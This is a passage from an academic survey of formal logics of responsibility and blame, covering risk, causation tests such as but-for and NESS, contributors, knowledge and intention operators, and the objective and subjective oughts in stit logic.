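Ordinary stit definitions can express responsibility for a risk, even when no harm occurs, once the language can describe chances. Treatment A guarantees that the proposition "the chance of death is above 10%" is true, and treatment C guarantees that it is false. An adviser who prescribes A is therefore actively responsible for that risk even under the strong condition, whether or not the patient dies. Similarly, Alice could have guaranteed that the victim's death was not certain by loading a blank. Two equally reckless drivers are then equally responsible for the danger, even if only one of them hits somebody.

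### How much should a reduction count?

On Streit's definitions, a reduction of any size is enough. An adviser who could have lowered the risk of death from 55% to 54.9% is responsible in the same way as one who could have lowered it to 10%.

One alternative is a fixed risk threshold. In *Group Responsibility for Exceeding Risk Threshold* (2023), Gladyshev and colleagues make a group responsible if the risk exceeds the threshold and the group could have avoided this. With a threshold of 20%, the adviser is responsible for choosing A or B. But with a threshold of 5%, she isn't responsible for choosing either, because no treatment brings the risk that low. In their later paper, they add that laws against endangerment usually don't specify a probability.

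The later paper also mentions a tolerance, so that a choice counts only if it is riskier than the safest option by some margin. A margin of 0.002 percentage points would give sensible verdicts in both examples. The car would be allowed to keep its speed but not to speed up, and the adviser would not be allowed to choose A or B. But this margin works only because it fits these numbers. The deciding factor seems to be the drawbacks of the safer option. Stopping means giving up the journey, while C has no stated drawback.

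Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, include this cost in their degree of blameworthiness. They compare the agent's action with each alternative and multiply the drop in probability by

(N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

where N is a number larger than the cost of any action. The degree is the highest result for any alternative. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, the drop in probability is 1, but a value of N close to the cost of dying makes Bob's degree nearly zero. The probabilities are the ones the agent should have had, so a doctor who never read the warnings about a drug can't appeal to her own low estimate of the danger.

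The choice of N can make a large difference. Suppose the adviser chooses A, and that B would have taken her 10 more units of effort and C 60 more. If N is 100, the comparison with B gives 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 and the comparison with C gives 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18, so her degree is the larger of the two, 0.225. If N is 1,000, the comparison with C gives 0.45 × 0.94 = 0.423, and her degree nearly doubles. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect N to vary with the situation and leave its value to the modeller.

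## Who caused an outcome that several agents brought about?

It can be hard to tell who caused an outcome even when nothing is left to chance. Lawyers and philosophers usually begin with the **but-for test**, which says that an action caused an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without it. When several agents act at once, we can apply the test by changing one agent's action and holding everyone else's fixed. How well the test works depends on how the actions combine.

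- **Underdetermination:** no single action is enough, but together they are. Alice and Bob push the parked car, and it takes both of them to move it.
- **Overdetermination:** fewer actions would have been enough. Two companies pollute the river, and either load alone would have killed the fish.
- **Preemption:** one action takes effect before another that would also have been enough. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it.

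The but-for test works for the car, because it would not have moved if either person had stood still. It fails for the river, because the fish would have died even if only one company had dumped its load, so by this test neither company killed them. It also fails for the bottle, since Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later if Suzy hadn't thrown hers.

Canavotto's formal version of the test requires that *every* other action open to the agent would have avoided the outcome, while the others-fixed reading of prevention requires this of only one. The difference matters when an agent has more than two options. Suppose a driver hits a pedestrian at 50 kilometres an hour. Braking would have avoided the accident, but driving at 60 would not. Canavotto's version implies that driving at 50 was not a but-for cause of the accident, which is surely wrong. The weaker version gives the right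 result here, but it handles the river case no better.

### Necessary parts of sufficient sets

The legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré described a more flexible test, which Richard Wright later developed in detail. Under this **NESS test**, a cause is a *necessary element of a sufficient set*. The set contains conditions that actually held and were together sufficient for the outcome, but would not have been sufficient without the cause. In the river example, company A's dumping is a sufficient set by itself. Removing it leaves the empty set, which is not sufficient, so A's dumping is a cause. B's dumping is a cause for the same reason.

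*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) objects that the test looks formal but doesn't define "sufficient". Stit logic offers a definition. The actions of a group G are sufficient for φ when [G]φ is true, which means that those actions guarantee φ whatever everyone else does.

The NESS test does not take into account what the agent's other options would have led to. As *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) points out, an action can pass even if its opposite would have completed a different sufficient set. Suppose a signalman can send a train left or right. He chooses left at the same moment that Bob chooses to block the left track and Carol chooses to block the right. The train crashes into Bob's barrier. The signalman's choice and Bob's were together sufficient for a crash, and neither was sufficient alone, so the signalman's choice passes the test, although the train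 would have crashed on the right track too.

Carol also passes the NESS test, even though the train never went near her barrier. With both tracks blocked, a crash was certain whatever the signalman did, and neither barrier alone would have guaranteed one. So if "sufficient" has its stit meaning, a person can count as a cause under the test because they helped to make an outcome unavoidable, even if they had nothing to do with how it came about.

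### Contributors and bystanders

Sergot gives two ways of finding the agents who were essential to an outcome. One is to find the minimal groups that guarantee φ, with the strict operator that Belnap and Perloff used to exclude d'Artagnan. The **contributors** are the agents who belong to at least one such group, and everyone else is a **mere bystander**.

One of Sergot's examples is a bomb that goes off if at least two of three people press their buttons. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol all press. No one's press is enough alone, and no one could have stopped the explosion alone, so none of them is actively or passively responsible. But any two of them guarantee the explosion by pressing, and each person belongs to such a pair, so all three are contributors. If Carol hadn't pressed, the only minimal group would have been Alice and Bob, and Carol would have been a bystander.

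Sergot's other way of finding contributors uses the formula

[Ag]φ ∧ ¬[Ag∖G]φ

It means that everybody's choices together guarantee φ, but the choices of those outside G do not. In effect, this applies the but-for test to a group, because φ could have failed even if everyone outside G had made the same choices. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (2025) makes a similar connection starting from causal models. If a group is an actual cause of an outcome, it had a strategy to prevent that outcome, provided the others acted as the causal model prescribes.

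With the three-button bomb, the minimal groups are the same pairs either way, but they differ with another of Sergot's bombs. That bomb goes off only if an officer and one of her own technicians press together. Officer P can work with technician S or T, but officer Q can work only with S.

| Who presses | Minimal groups that guarantee the explosion | Minimal groups that satisfy the formula | Contributors |
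|---|---|---|---|
| all four | {P, S}, {P, T}, {Q, S} | {P, Q}, {P, S}, {S, T} | all four |
| everyone except T | {P, S}, {Q, S} | {S}, {P, Q} | P, Q and S |
| everyone except S | {P, T} | {P}, {T} | P and T |

In the last row, officer Q presses her button but is still a bystander, because T isn't one of her technicians.

The groups differ, but the contributors are the same. Sergot states that this always holds when everybody's choices together guarantee an outcome that wasn't settled. To see why, suppose agent *a* belongs to a minimal group G that guarantees φ. Let N be the group consisting of *a* and everyone outside G. The agents outside N are G∖{*a*}, who do not guarantee φ, so N satisfies the formula. Let M be a minimal subgroup of N that still satisfies it. M must contain a member of G, since otherwise all of G would be outside M and would guarantee φ. The only member of G in N is *a*,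 so *a* belongs to M. The converse follows by the same argument with the two kinds of group exchanged.

People can contribute by doing nothing. Sergot counts both Leave voters and abstainers as contributors to the result of the 2016 Brexit referendum, and Remain voters as bystanders. Leave voters made up less than half of the electorate, so their votes guaranteed victory only if enough other people abstained. Including the abstainers is reasonable, since they could have voted, but the definition gives them the same status as Leave voters, just as it gives the polluter the same status as the water authority that failed to flush the river.

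### Does somebody always contribute?

Drawing on the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, Parker and colleagues define **contributive responsibility**. An agent *a* is contributively responsible for φ if φ occurs and there is a group J, with *a* as a member, such that

[J]φ ∧ ¬[J∖{a}]φ

In their example, three men push a car off a cliff when two would have been enough, so the case has the same structure as the three-button bomb. The definition doesn't require the group J to be minimal, but it still picks out exactly Sergot's contributors. Any minimal subgroup of J that guarantees φ must include *a*, because J∖{*a*} doesn't guarantee φ.

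Parker and colleagues prove that contributive responsibility is **complete**, meaning that whenever an outcome occurs, either it was inevitable or at least one agent is contributively responsible for it. This definition therefore leaves no responsibility gaps. The proof starts with the group of all agents, which guarantees the outcome because their actions together determine what happens. It then removes the agents one by one until none are left. If the outcome was not inevitable, the empty group does not guarantee it, so at some step the remaining group stops guaranteeing the outcome. The agent removed at that step is contributively responsible.

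The proof depends on the assumption that the agents' actions determine everything. When Alice leaves the vase outside and it rains, everybody's choices together don't guarantee the damage, because it might not have rained. So nobody is contributively responsible. We can avoid this problem by using ⟨Ag⟩φ, as Sergot did for the firing squad. Alice is then the only contributor to the *possibility* that the vase would be ruined. The argument for completeness then holds, as long as some combination of the agents' choices would have ruled the damage out.

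Completeness is also useful in planning. Suppose several agents want to avoid an outcome but can't communicate, and each chooses a plan under which she could not be passively responsible for it, whatever the others do. Parker and colleagues prove that the outcome will not occur unless it is inevitable. If it occurred without being inevitable, completeness would mean that some agent was contributively responsible, so her action was essential to a group that guaranteed the outcome. Then, with the rest of the group acting as before, the agents outside it could act so that her plan leads to the outcome and another plan of hers avoids it. She would be passively responsible in that case, which contradicts how she chose her plan. But agents can't always find such a plan, as the example of the robot with the plant showed.

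### Actions that oppose each other

*Causal Agency and Responsibility* (Baltag, Canavotto and Smets 2021) adds structure to stit models to separate those who cause harm from those who fail to stop it. Canavotto's thesis develops the same account, beginning with a simple case. Alice shoots and kills Dan. Beth could have saved him by hitting Alice's arm, but she is petrified with fear and stands still. Alice's shot didn't guarantee Dan's death, so she isn't actively responsible. The only minimal group that guarantees it is Alice and Beth, so both are contributors, although a jury would hardly treat them alike.

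The new models label each choice with an **action type**, such as "Alice shoots Dan". An agent can be doing such an action even if she doesn't succeed. The models also specify when one action **opposes** another, meaning that the first generally interferes with the second. For example, Beth's hitting Alice's arm opposes Alice's shooting Dan. No action opposes itself, and an action that opposes part of a group's action opposes the whole.

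An outcome is an **expected result** of an action if it follows on every open history where the agent performs the action and nobody does anything that opposes it. Dan's death is an expected result of Alice's shot, because we set aside the histories where Beth hits Alice's arm. It isn't an expected result of Beth's standing still, because Dan lives if Alice doesn't shoot.

Baltag and colleagues then define three kinds of causal responsibility:

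- An agent is **potentially responsible** for φ if φ is an expected result of her action, φ occurs, and φ was not settled.
- She is **strongly responsible** if, in addition, her action passes the but-for test and she had another action available.
- She is **plainly responsible** if she is potentially responsible, her action passes the NESS test and she had another action available.

Alice is responsible for Dan's death in all three senses, and Beth in none. But if it was already settled that Alice would shoot, Dan's death becomes an expected result of Beth's standing still, so Beth is strongly responsible and Alice is only potentially responsible. Canavotto replies that we would need to know how Alice came to have no choice, which requires a theory of actions over time.

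### Four people and a shooting

In a longer version of the story, Alice and Carl both aim at Dan's heart, Diana aims at his legs, and Beth stands still. Suppose a shot to the heart is always fatal, a shot to the legs never is, and Beth could have spoiled Alice's shot but not Carl's. Everyone had another action available. The minimal groups that guarantee Dan's death are Carl alone, and Alice together with Beth.

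| | Death expected? | But-for test | NESS test | Potentially responsible | Strongly responsible | Plainly responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | yes | fails | passes | yes | no | yes |
| Carl | yes | fails | passes | yes | no | yes |
| Diana | no | fails | fails | no | no | no |
| Beth | no | fails | passes | no | no | no |

Nobody is strongly responsible, because Dan would still have died even if any one of them had acted differently. Alice and Carl are plainly responsible, as they should be. Beth passes the NESS test, so only the requirement about expected results keeps her from being plainly responsible too.

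Potential responsibility covers people who try and fail to bring about an outcome that someone else brings about. In another of Canavotto's cases, Diana runs in front of Carl's bullet while Alice's bullet kills Dan. Carl is potentially but not plainly responsible for the death, which fits Canavotto's remark that he could be charged with attempted murder but not homicide.

The account gives less convincing results when several people bring about an outcome. If Alice and Carl push Dan off a cliff and both pushes were needed, neither is individually responsible in any of the three senses, because one push wasn't expected to kill him. Only the pair is responsible. If three people push when two would have been enough, each pair is plainly responsible, but no individual is. Canavotto's reason is that each person's contribution may have been accidental. But whether it was accidental seems to depend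 on what the person knew and intended, which causal responsibility is supposed to leave aside. Contributive responsibility handles this case better, because it includes everyone who pushed.

Accomplices raise a similar problem. In Canavotto's example of opposing actions, Alice is closing her shop when Beth grabs her, and Carl gets in through the open door. Without Beth's help, Carl would have been shut out. But grabbing Alice isn't expected to result in Carl's being inside, since he might have gone home. So under the definitions, Beth is not individually responsible for his getting in, even though her action passes both the but-for and the NESS tests. The definitions treat her the same way as a bystander who is too frightened to move.

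Group responsibility doesn't distinguish these two cases either. Beth and Carl are strongly responsible as a pair for his getting into the shop, but in the original shooting, Alice and the petrified Beth are also strongly responsible as a pair for Dan's death. The second result conflicts with Canavotto's claim that, in the framework, a group is responsible only when no member stands out as a substantial contributor, because Alice clearly does.

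### Billy and Suzy's rocks

All the accounts so far have trouble with preemption. In a basic stit model, Suzy and Billy each choose whether to throw, and the bottle breaks if either does. This has the same structure as the river case where either load is enough, so no stit formula about the broken bottle can distinguish the two cases. Suzy and Billy are both actively responsible under the weak condition, and both are contributors.

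Adding an opposing relation doesn't help. Even if Suzy's throw opposes Billy's, a broken bottle is still an expected result of his throw, and his throw is sufficient to produce it. He is therefore plainly responsible for breaking the bottle, even though his rock never touched it.

*Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) explains that a causal model needs a variable whose value depends on which potential cause was the actual one in order to handle preemption. In the bottle example, the variable could record whether Suzy's rock hit the bottle.

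Karimian, Khan and Lespérance (2026), in *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures*, use the order of events instead. In their models, all agents move simultaneously at each step. To find the causes of an outcome, we go through the history backwards:

1. Find the joint move that made the outcome true, after which it stayed true until the end.
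2. Find the earlier joint moves that made this move possible or enabled it to have its effect.
3. In each joint move, replace as many individual moves as possible with "wait", a move that has no effects, while keeping the rest sufficient for the outcome.

The remaining moves form a causal chain. An outcome can have several chains, and an agent is causally responsible if one of her moves belongs to a complete chain.

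In their version of the bottle example, Suzy has small stones and needs two throws to break the bottle, while Billy has a large stone and needs only one. Suppose both pick up their stones at the first step, Suzy throws at the second and third, and Billy throws at the fourth. The bottle breaks at the third step, so Billy's throw isn't part of any chain. In another scenario, Suzy has already thrown once when she and Billy throw at the same step, and the bottle breaks. This is overdetermination, and there are two chains. One consists of Suzy picking up her stones and throwing twice, and the other of Billy picking up his stone and throwing it.

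This solves the problem when the competing actions take effect at different steps. In the usual story, Suzy and Billy throw together and her rock is faster. In a model where rocks hit as soon as people throw them, this would count as overdetermination. To get the right result, the modeller would have to represent the rocks' flight as further steps, so that Suzy's rock could arrive before Billy's.

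The method also handles a cause with a backup. Two killers each put half a lethal dose in a drink, a waiter serves it, and a guard who could have intervened does nothing. If the waiter hadn't served the drink, one of the killers would have. Karimian and colleagues compare causal responsibility for the attempted murder with passive responsibility, holding the other agents' strategies fixed:

| | Causally responsible | Passively responsible |
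|---|---|---|
| The two killers together | yes | yes |
| The waiter | yes | no |
| The guard | no | yes |

The waiter couldn't have prevented the attempt but contributed to it by serving the drink. The guard could have prevented it, but did nothing that was part of a chain that led to the attempt, so neither definition alone describes everyone's part in the event.

### Who decides which actions oppose each other?

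Baltag and colleagues can treat Alice and Beth differently only because the modeller specifies which actions oppose each other. The main objection is that this gives the modeller too much power over the result. Suppose that in the original shooting we leave out the fact that Beth's hitting Alice's arm opposes Alice's shot. We must then count the histories where Beth spoils the shot, so death is no longer an expected result of shooting and Alice isn't responsible in any sense. Or suppose we add that Alice's holding her fire opposes Beth's standing still. Beth's action is then unopposed only when Alice shoots, so death is an expected result of standing still, and Beth is strongly responsible. The formal conditions on the opposing relation allow either change.

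Canavotto replies that this is "not a limit but a feature" of the framework, which separates building a causal story from justifying it. She draws on Halpern, who similarly defends causal models by arguing that people who agree on what causation is may still disagree about which model fits the world, and that this is what they should argue about. To convict Beth, a prosecutor would have to make the openly stated claim, which nobody would believe, that holding fire interferes with standing still.

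That is a good answer to absurd models, but the comparison with causal models is limited. A wrong equation in a causal model will usually produce a wrong prediction about what happens under some combination of actions. An opposing relation yields no such predictions, so two modellers could agree on every possible history and every available choice and still disagree about whether one action opposes another.

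Canavotto suggests that opposition might be defined by the goals associated with types of action. For example, one action might oppose another if achieving the first action's goal makes achieving the second's less likely. This would give modellers a way to check whether two actions are opposed. Goals could also help with another problem she raises, that Alice counts as responsible for Beth's fainting if the sound of Alice's shot causes it. However, using goals would bring something close to intention into an account of responsibility that was meant to do without it.

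What counts as the "wait" move in Karimian and colleagues' models also depends on the modeller's judgment. Suppose Alice is holding a climber's rope and lets go, and the climber falls. If waiting means continuing to hold the rope, letting go is a cause of the fall. If waiting means making no effort, replacing her move with "wait" changes nothing, so letting go is not a cause.

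## What turns causal responsibility into blame?

A driver approaches a crossing where a traffic officer is holding up a stop sign. She doesn't stop, and the officer dies. Ramírez Abarca's doctoral thesis, *Logics of Responsibility* (2023), gives several versions of this case. In one, the driver wants to keep going. In another, a gunman in the car threatens to shoot her family if she stops. In a third, a hacker has swapped the functions of the pedals, so the car speeds up when she presses the brake. A purely causal definition gives the same result for all three drivers, but most people would blame the first severely, the second less and the third hardly at all.

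Criminal law usually requires a guilty mind (*mens rea*) as well as a guilty act (*actus reus*). Broersen (2009), in *Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of 'Mens Rea'*, which a journal published in 2011, set out to express this in stit logic. He started from the five grades of culpability in American law, which run from most to least culpable:

- **Purposefully:** the agent's conscious aim is to act in this way.
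- **Knowingly:** the agent is certain that the act will have the result.
- **Recklessly:** the agent is aware of the circumstances and goes ahead anyway. Broersen takes this to mean knowingly risking an unlawful outcome.
- **Negligently:** the agent is unaware of the danger, but a reasonable person would have been aware of it.
- **Strict liability:** the agent's state of mind is irrelevant.

According to Ramírez Abarca, this analysis distinguishes three categories of responsibility. An agent has **causal responsibility** for an outcome if she brought it about, **informational responsibility** if she did so knowingly, and **motivational responsibility** if she did so knowingly and intentionally.

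### Operators for knowledge and intention

To express these categories, we need two new operators. Each formula below concerns one agent *a*, so the operators need no subscripts.

Kφ means that the agent knows φ. It is true at a moment-history pair if φ is true at every pair she can't tell apart from that one. She can never tell apart two histories in her own choice cell, so she can't know what other agents are choosing at the same moment. K[a]φ means that she *knowingly* sees to it that φ.

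Two of Broersen's examples show why blame requires both an alternative and knowledge. In the first, a man thrown off a high building survives by landing on another person, who dies. He knew he would hit that person but had no choice. In the second, a train passenger sits down next to someone and infects him with a fatal disease. The passenger could have sat elsewhere but didn't know he was ill. Broersen concludes that neither man committed a guilty act.

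Iφ means that the agent intends φ. Ramírez Abarca represents an intention as a set of possibilities that the agent can't rule out before she chooses. Iφ is true if φ holds in every possibility in at least one of her intentions. Any two intentions must overlap, so she can't intend both φ and ¬φ. She always knows what she intends. She can intend to see to something and fail, so I[a]φ doesn't imply [a]φ.

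### The six formulas

Each category has an active and a passive form, and Ramírez Abarca defines all six with the strong alternative condition.

| Category | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Causal, active | [a]φ ∧ ◇[a]¬φ | She guaranteed φ and could have prevented it. |
| Causal, passive | φ ∧ ◇[a]¬φ | φ happened, and she could have prevented it. |
| Informational, active | K[a]φ ∧ ◇K[a]¬φ | She knowingly guaranteed φ and could have knowingly prevented it. |
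| Informational, passive | φ ∧ K¬[a]¬φ ∧ ◇K[a]¬φ | φ happened, she knew she wasn't preventing it, and she could have knowingly prevented it. |
| Motivational, active | K[a]φ ∧ I[a]φ ∧ ◇K[a]¬φ | As for informational, and she also intended to guarantee φ. |
| Motivational, passive | φ ∧ K¬[a]¬φ ∧ I¬[a]¬φ ∧ ◇K[a]¬φ | As for informational, and she also intended not to prevent φ. |

Motivational responsibility implies informational responsibility, which implies causal responsibility, because whatever an agent knows is true. The active form still implies the passive form in each category, because in this logic an agent knows the logical consequences of what she knows and intends the logical consequences of what she intends. None of these implications holds in reverse. For example, a lifeguard who knowingly lets a swimmer drown, when somebody else could also have stepped in, has passive informational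 responsibility but no active responsibility.

Two histories are enough to model the driver's case at first. In *h*₁ she drives on and the officer dies, and in *h*₂ she stops. The driver who wants to keep going knows which choice she is making, so she knowingly guarantees the death, and by stopping she would have knowingly prevented it. One of her intentions is the set that contains only *h*₁, so she also intends to guarantee the death, and she is responsible in all six ways.

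The driver with the gunman has the same choices and the same knowledge. If none of her intentions is confined to *h*₁, she doesn't intend to guarantee the death, and her responsibility is only causal and informational.

To model the hacked car, we need a second moment, at which the pedals work normally. The driver can't tell this moment from the actual one. Pressing the brake guarantees the death in the hacked car but not in the normal one, so she doesn't know that she is guaranteeing it. She is causally responsible as long as she had another way to stop, and Ramírez Abarca supposes that she could have used the handbrake.

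| Driver | Causal | Informational | Motivational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to keep going | yes | yes | yes |
| Acts under threat | yes | yes | no |
| Has a hacked car | yes | no | no |

An earlier version of the theory, in *A Stit Logic of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2022), had no condition about alternatives. It defined passive causal responsibility as φ ∧ ¬[a]¬φ. Because ¬[a]¬φ follows from φ, this definition makes every agent passively responsible for everything that happens.

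### Knowing before the act and knowing during it

K[a]φ means that the agent knows, while acting, that her choice guarantees φ, and ◇K[a]¬φ means that she knows, before acting, which choice would prevent φ. Knowing that some choice would prevent φ isn't enough, as a well-known puzzle about miners shows. Ten miners are in one of two shafts, floodwater is coming, and the rescuers don't know which shaft the miners are in. All ten live if the rescuers block the right shaft, all ten drown if they block the wrong one, and one drowns if they block neither. The rescuers know that one of their choices would save everybody, so K◇[r]¬drown is true, where r stands for the rescuers and "drown" means that at least one miner drowns. But they don't know which choice it is, so ◇K[r]¬drown is false.

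Naumov and Tao use both kinds of knowledge. An agent is passively responsible for an outcome only if she knew before acting how to prevent it. She is responsible for seeing to it only if she knew while acting that her choice guaranteed it. They illustrate the difference with three kinds of execution.

| Execution | Did the shooter know how to prevent the death? | Did the shooter know that firing guaranteed it? |
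|---|---|---|
| Single shooter | yes | yes |
| Squad with only live rounds | no | yes |
| Squad with some blanks | no | no |

A single shooter is responsible in both senses. In a squad with only live rounds, everyone who fires is still responsible for seeing to the death, because each knows that the shot will kill. If some rifles hold blanks, nobody is responsible in either sense. The shooters may learn from the recoil whether they fired a blank, but only after the shot. Nobody is responsible even if only one rifle holds a live round, because the person holding it didn't know that they could have prevented the death.

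The results for the squad with blanks are hard to accept. In the US military procedure that Naumov and Tao quote, an officer loads eight rifles, one to three of them with blanks. So each shooter has a chance of between 5/8 and 7/8 of holding a live round, and firing it still guarantees the death. The blanks only prevent the shooters from having the certainty that K requires.

Ramírez Abarca's strong condition also clears the squad with only live rounds, and his definitions that include knowledge are similarly lenient. In his example, a gambler forfeits a bet, which makes losing certain, although he might have won by betting on heads or tails. The gambler knowingly loses but isn't informationally responsible for losing, because he couldn't have knowingly won.

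### Objective and subjective oughts

Knowing and intending an outcome don't yet make an agent blameworthy, since a surgeon also knowingly and intentionally saves a patient. Ramírez Abarca decides between praise and blame by asking what the agent ought to have done. His models give each history a number for how good it is. One choice is at least as good as another if, whatever the other agents do, every history it allows is at least as good as every history the other allows. A choice is optimal if no other choice is better. He then defines two kinds of ought:

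- **Objective ought (Oφ):** every optimal choice guarantees φ.
- **Subjective ought (Sφ):** the same, except that we compare the choices across all the situations that the agent can't tell apart from the actual one.

If the miners are in shaft A, blocking A is objectively best, so the rescuers objectively ought to block a shaft. But they have no such subjective ought, because each of their three choices is worse than another in one of the two situations. A subjective ought applies only if the agent could knowingly fulfil it. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (2019) gives the example of doctors who ought to stop a patient's bleeding but have an excuse if they don't know how.

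The two oughts give four levels. At the first three, bringing about φ earns praise and failing to do so earns blame.

| Level | Oughts | Example of φ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oφ and Sφ | A driver stops at the crossing. |
| 2 | Sφ only | A gambler forfeits a bet when forfeiting pays as much as winning. |
| 3 | Oφ only | The rescuers block a shaft. |
| 4 | neither | Somebody leaves a footprint on a busy road. |

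At Level 2, forfeiting is the only choice that guarantees a payoff, but betting correctly would have been just as good. At Level 4, the agent receives neither praise nor blame unless they ought to have brought about ¬φ.

Within each level, the three categories determine the degree, which is **low** if the agent has only causal responsibility, **middle** if she also has informational responsibility, and **high** if she has all three. The three drivers deserve high, middle and low blame. Praise works the same way. A driver who tries to speed past the crossing but presses the brake by mistake deserves only low praise for stopping. A basketball captain who passes to a better-placed teammate only because the coach has threatened to fire him deserves middle praise.

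A higher level means more praise or blame only when the degree is the same, so high blame at Level 2 may exceed low blame at Level 1. At a given degree, active responsibility counts for a little more than passive responsibility. Ramírez Abarca leaves open how to compare a high passive degree with a middle active one.

The results at Level 3 depend heavily on how we describe φ. Suppose the miners are in shaft A and the rescuers deliberately block neither shaft. They deserve high blame if φ is "a shaft is blocked", but only low blame if φ is "all ten miners live", because they couldn't have knowingly saved everyone. If they deliberately block shaft B instead, they deserve high praise for seeing to it that a shaft is blocked, even though all ten miners drown. We could avoid this praise by using the most specific description of what they ought to do, "shaft A is blocked", but then rescuers who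 cautiously block neither shaft would still deserve high blame.

Subjective oughts also ignore how likely the different situations are. In the hacked car, the handbrake works whether or not the pedals were swapped, while the brake pedal works only if they weren't. So the handbrake is the better choice, and any driver who can't rule out such a hack subjectively ought to use it. If we make stopping with the handbrake slightly worse than stopping with the pedal, neither choice is better in both situations. But then the driver no longer subjectively ought to stop, because pressing the brake pedal is also optimal and doesn't guarantee stopping.

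Ramírez Abarca and Broersen's version has a third, belief-based ought, which requires the choice with the highest expected value. If the rescuers think the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking one saves five miners on average and blocking neither saves nine, so they ought to block neither. In the thesis, Ramírez Abarca supposes that the rescuers think they hear voices from shaft A and assign a probability of 0.91 to the miners being there. Blocking A then saves 9.1 miners on average, so they ought to block it. If the miners turn out to be in shaft B, he thinks the rescuers should be blamed less because they followed this ought.

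### Acting under threat

The middle degree is meant for agents like the driver with the gunman, who know what they are doing but don't intend it. However, Ramírez Abarca's axioms make it hard to place her there. One is that if an agent knows before acting that something is true no matter what anyone chooses, she intends it (□Kφ → Iφ). Another is that if she intends both φ and φ → ψ, she intends ψ.

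Suppose the driver knows that her family will live only if she drives on, and that driving on will kill the officer. Whatever she chooses, she therefore knows that if her family lives, she guarantees the officer's death. By the first axiom, she intends this conditional to be true. If she also intends that her family live, the second axiom implies that she intends to guarantee the officer's death. She then has motivational responsibility and deserves high blame, like the driver who simply wanted to keep going.

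The same argument applies to every side effect that an agent foresees with certainty. Ramírez Abarca defends the second axiom by saying that his agents are ideal reasoners. He also defines a narrower kind of intention that excludes whatever the agent knew to be unavoidable. But this definition doesn't exclude the driver's side effect, because she could have stopped.

It seems better to represent the threat in the values of the histories. If the deaths of her family count heavily enough against stopping, she no longer ought to stop, and the question of blame doesn't arise in the same way. This treats her as having a strong reason to drive on, which fits the story better than saying she didn't intend to.

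### Recklessness

The low degree is too broad. Suppose Alice picks up one of two rifles, knowing only that one of them is loaded, and fires at Dan because she wants to kill him. Her rifle is the loaded one, and Dan dies. She didn't know that her shot would kill him, so she has neither informational nor motivational responsibility and gets the same low degree as the driver of the hacked car. Ramírez Abarca's formulas for the degrees give her no degree at all, because the formula for the low degree excludes agents who intended the outcome and could have knowingly prevented it. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen's earlier version handled such cases better, because it had a separate degree for agents who act intentionally but without knowledge.

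Broersen deals with recklessness by defining different kinds of duty. He uses a special proposition V, which means that a violation has occurred. Leaving aside that actions in his logic take effect at the next moment, three of his definitions of a duty to see to it that φ are:

- **Strict liability:** □(¬[a]φ → [a]V). It is a violation not to guarantee φ.
- **Recklessly:** □(¬K[a]φ → [a]V). It is a violation not to *knowingly* guarantee φ.
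- **Knowingly:** □(K[a]¬φ → [a]V). It is a violation only to knowingly guarantee ¬φ.

The difference between the last two duties matters for the squad with blanks. Let φ be "this shooter doesn't fire a live round". Shooters who fire don't know whether their round is live, so they violate the second duty but not the third. They could have complied with both by not firing.

Two problems remain. First, Broersen holds that strict liability is the most demanding standard, since it allows no excuse based on the agent's state of mind. But on his definitions the second duty is more demanding, because an agent who guarantees φ without knowing it violates only the second duty. Second, the driver of the hacked car also violates this duty. She couldn't rule out that somebody had swapped the pedals, so she didn't knowingly guarantee that the car would stop.

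To separate her from the shooters, we need to represent belief as well as knowledge. Ramírez Abarca proposes a formula for recklessness that uses an operator B, where Bφ means that the agent assigns φ a probability of 1. If θ describes what she did and φ is the outcome she ought to have brought about, the important clause is

B◇([a]θ → ¬φ)

This clause should mean that she believed her action might lead to the harm. But a conditional is true whenever its first part is false, so the clause is true of anyone who believes she could have refrained from θ. The driver of the hacked car believed she could have left the brake pedal alone, so by this formula she was reckless.

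The clause ¬B¬[a]¬φ works better. It means that the agent didn't rule out that her choice guaranteed the harm. This is true of the shooters and false of a driver who was sure her pedals worked normally. However, the clause counts an agent as reckless for even the slightest doubt, so we would still need a threshold for how much risk is too much.

Ramírez Abarca treats the other grades more simply. He uses active causal responsibility for strict liability. For negligence, he asks what a second, "reasonable" agent would have known, whereas Broersen groups negligence with strict liability. Ramírez Abarca's formulas for acting knowingly and purposefully require the agent to know that she ought not to do what she did, which is hard to reconcile with the legal principle that ignorance of the law is no excuse.

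### Blame without an ought

Other logicians define blameworthiness without mentioning obligations. In the simplest version, from Naumov and Tao (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games*, a group is blameable for an outcome if the outcome occurred and the group had a strategy to prevent it. For settings where agents lack information, Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Blameworthiness in Games with Imperfect Information*, also require the group to have known that it had such a strategy and what the strategy was. For a single agent and a single choice, this amounts to

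φ ∧ ◇K[a]¬φ

In *An Epistemic Logic of Blameworthiness*, Naumov and Tao (2020) also require the group to be a minimal one with this knowledge, which excludes bystanders.

Under this definition, the rescuers in the miners example are rightly not blameworthy when one miner drowns, because they knew of no way to save all ten. We don't need to decide what they ought to have done. But the definition is too broad, because it also covers agents who had no reason to expect harm. In another example from Ramírez Abarca's thesis, a doctor gives a patient an anaesthetic before surgery, not knowing that he has just eaten, and the combination kills him. She knew that giving no anaesthetic would have ruled out this death, so the formula makes her blameworthy. Ramírez Abarca's definition of passive informational responsibility adds the clause K¬[a]¬φ, which requires the agent to know that she is failing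 to prevent φ. The doctor didn't know this, so she has only causal responsibility.

Without an ought, the formula also applies to good outcomes. A surgeon who saves a patient could have knowingly let him die, so the formula makes her "blameworthy" for his survival. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that they implicitly had bad outcomes in mind when they used the word. Restricting the definition to bad outcomes helps, but it still ignores whether the agent had a duty to prevent them. Someone who accepts a job knows she could have spared a rival disappointment by withdrawing. The disappointment is bad, but hardly anyone would blame her for it.

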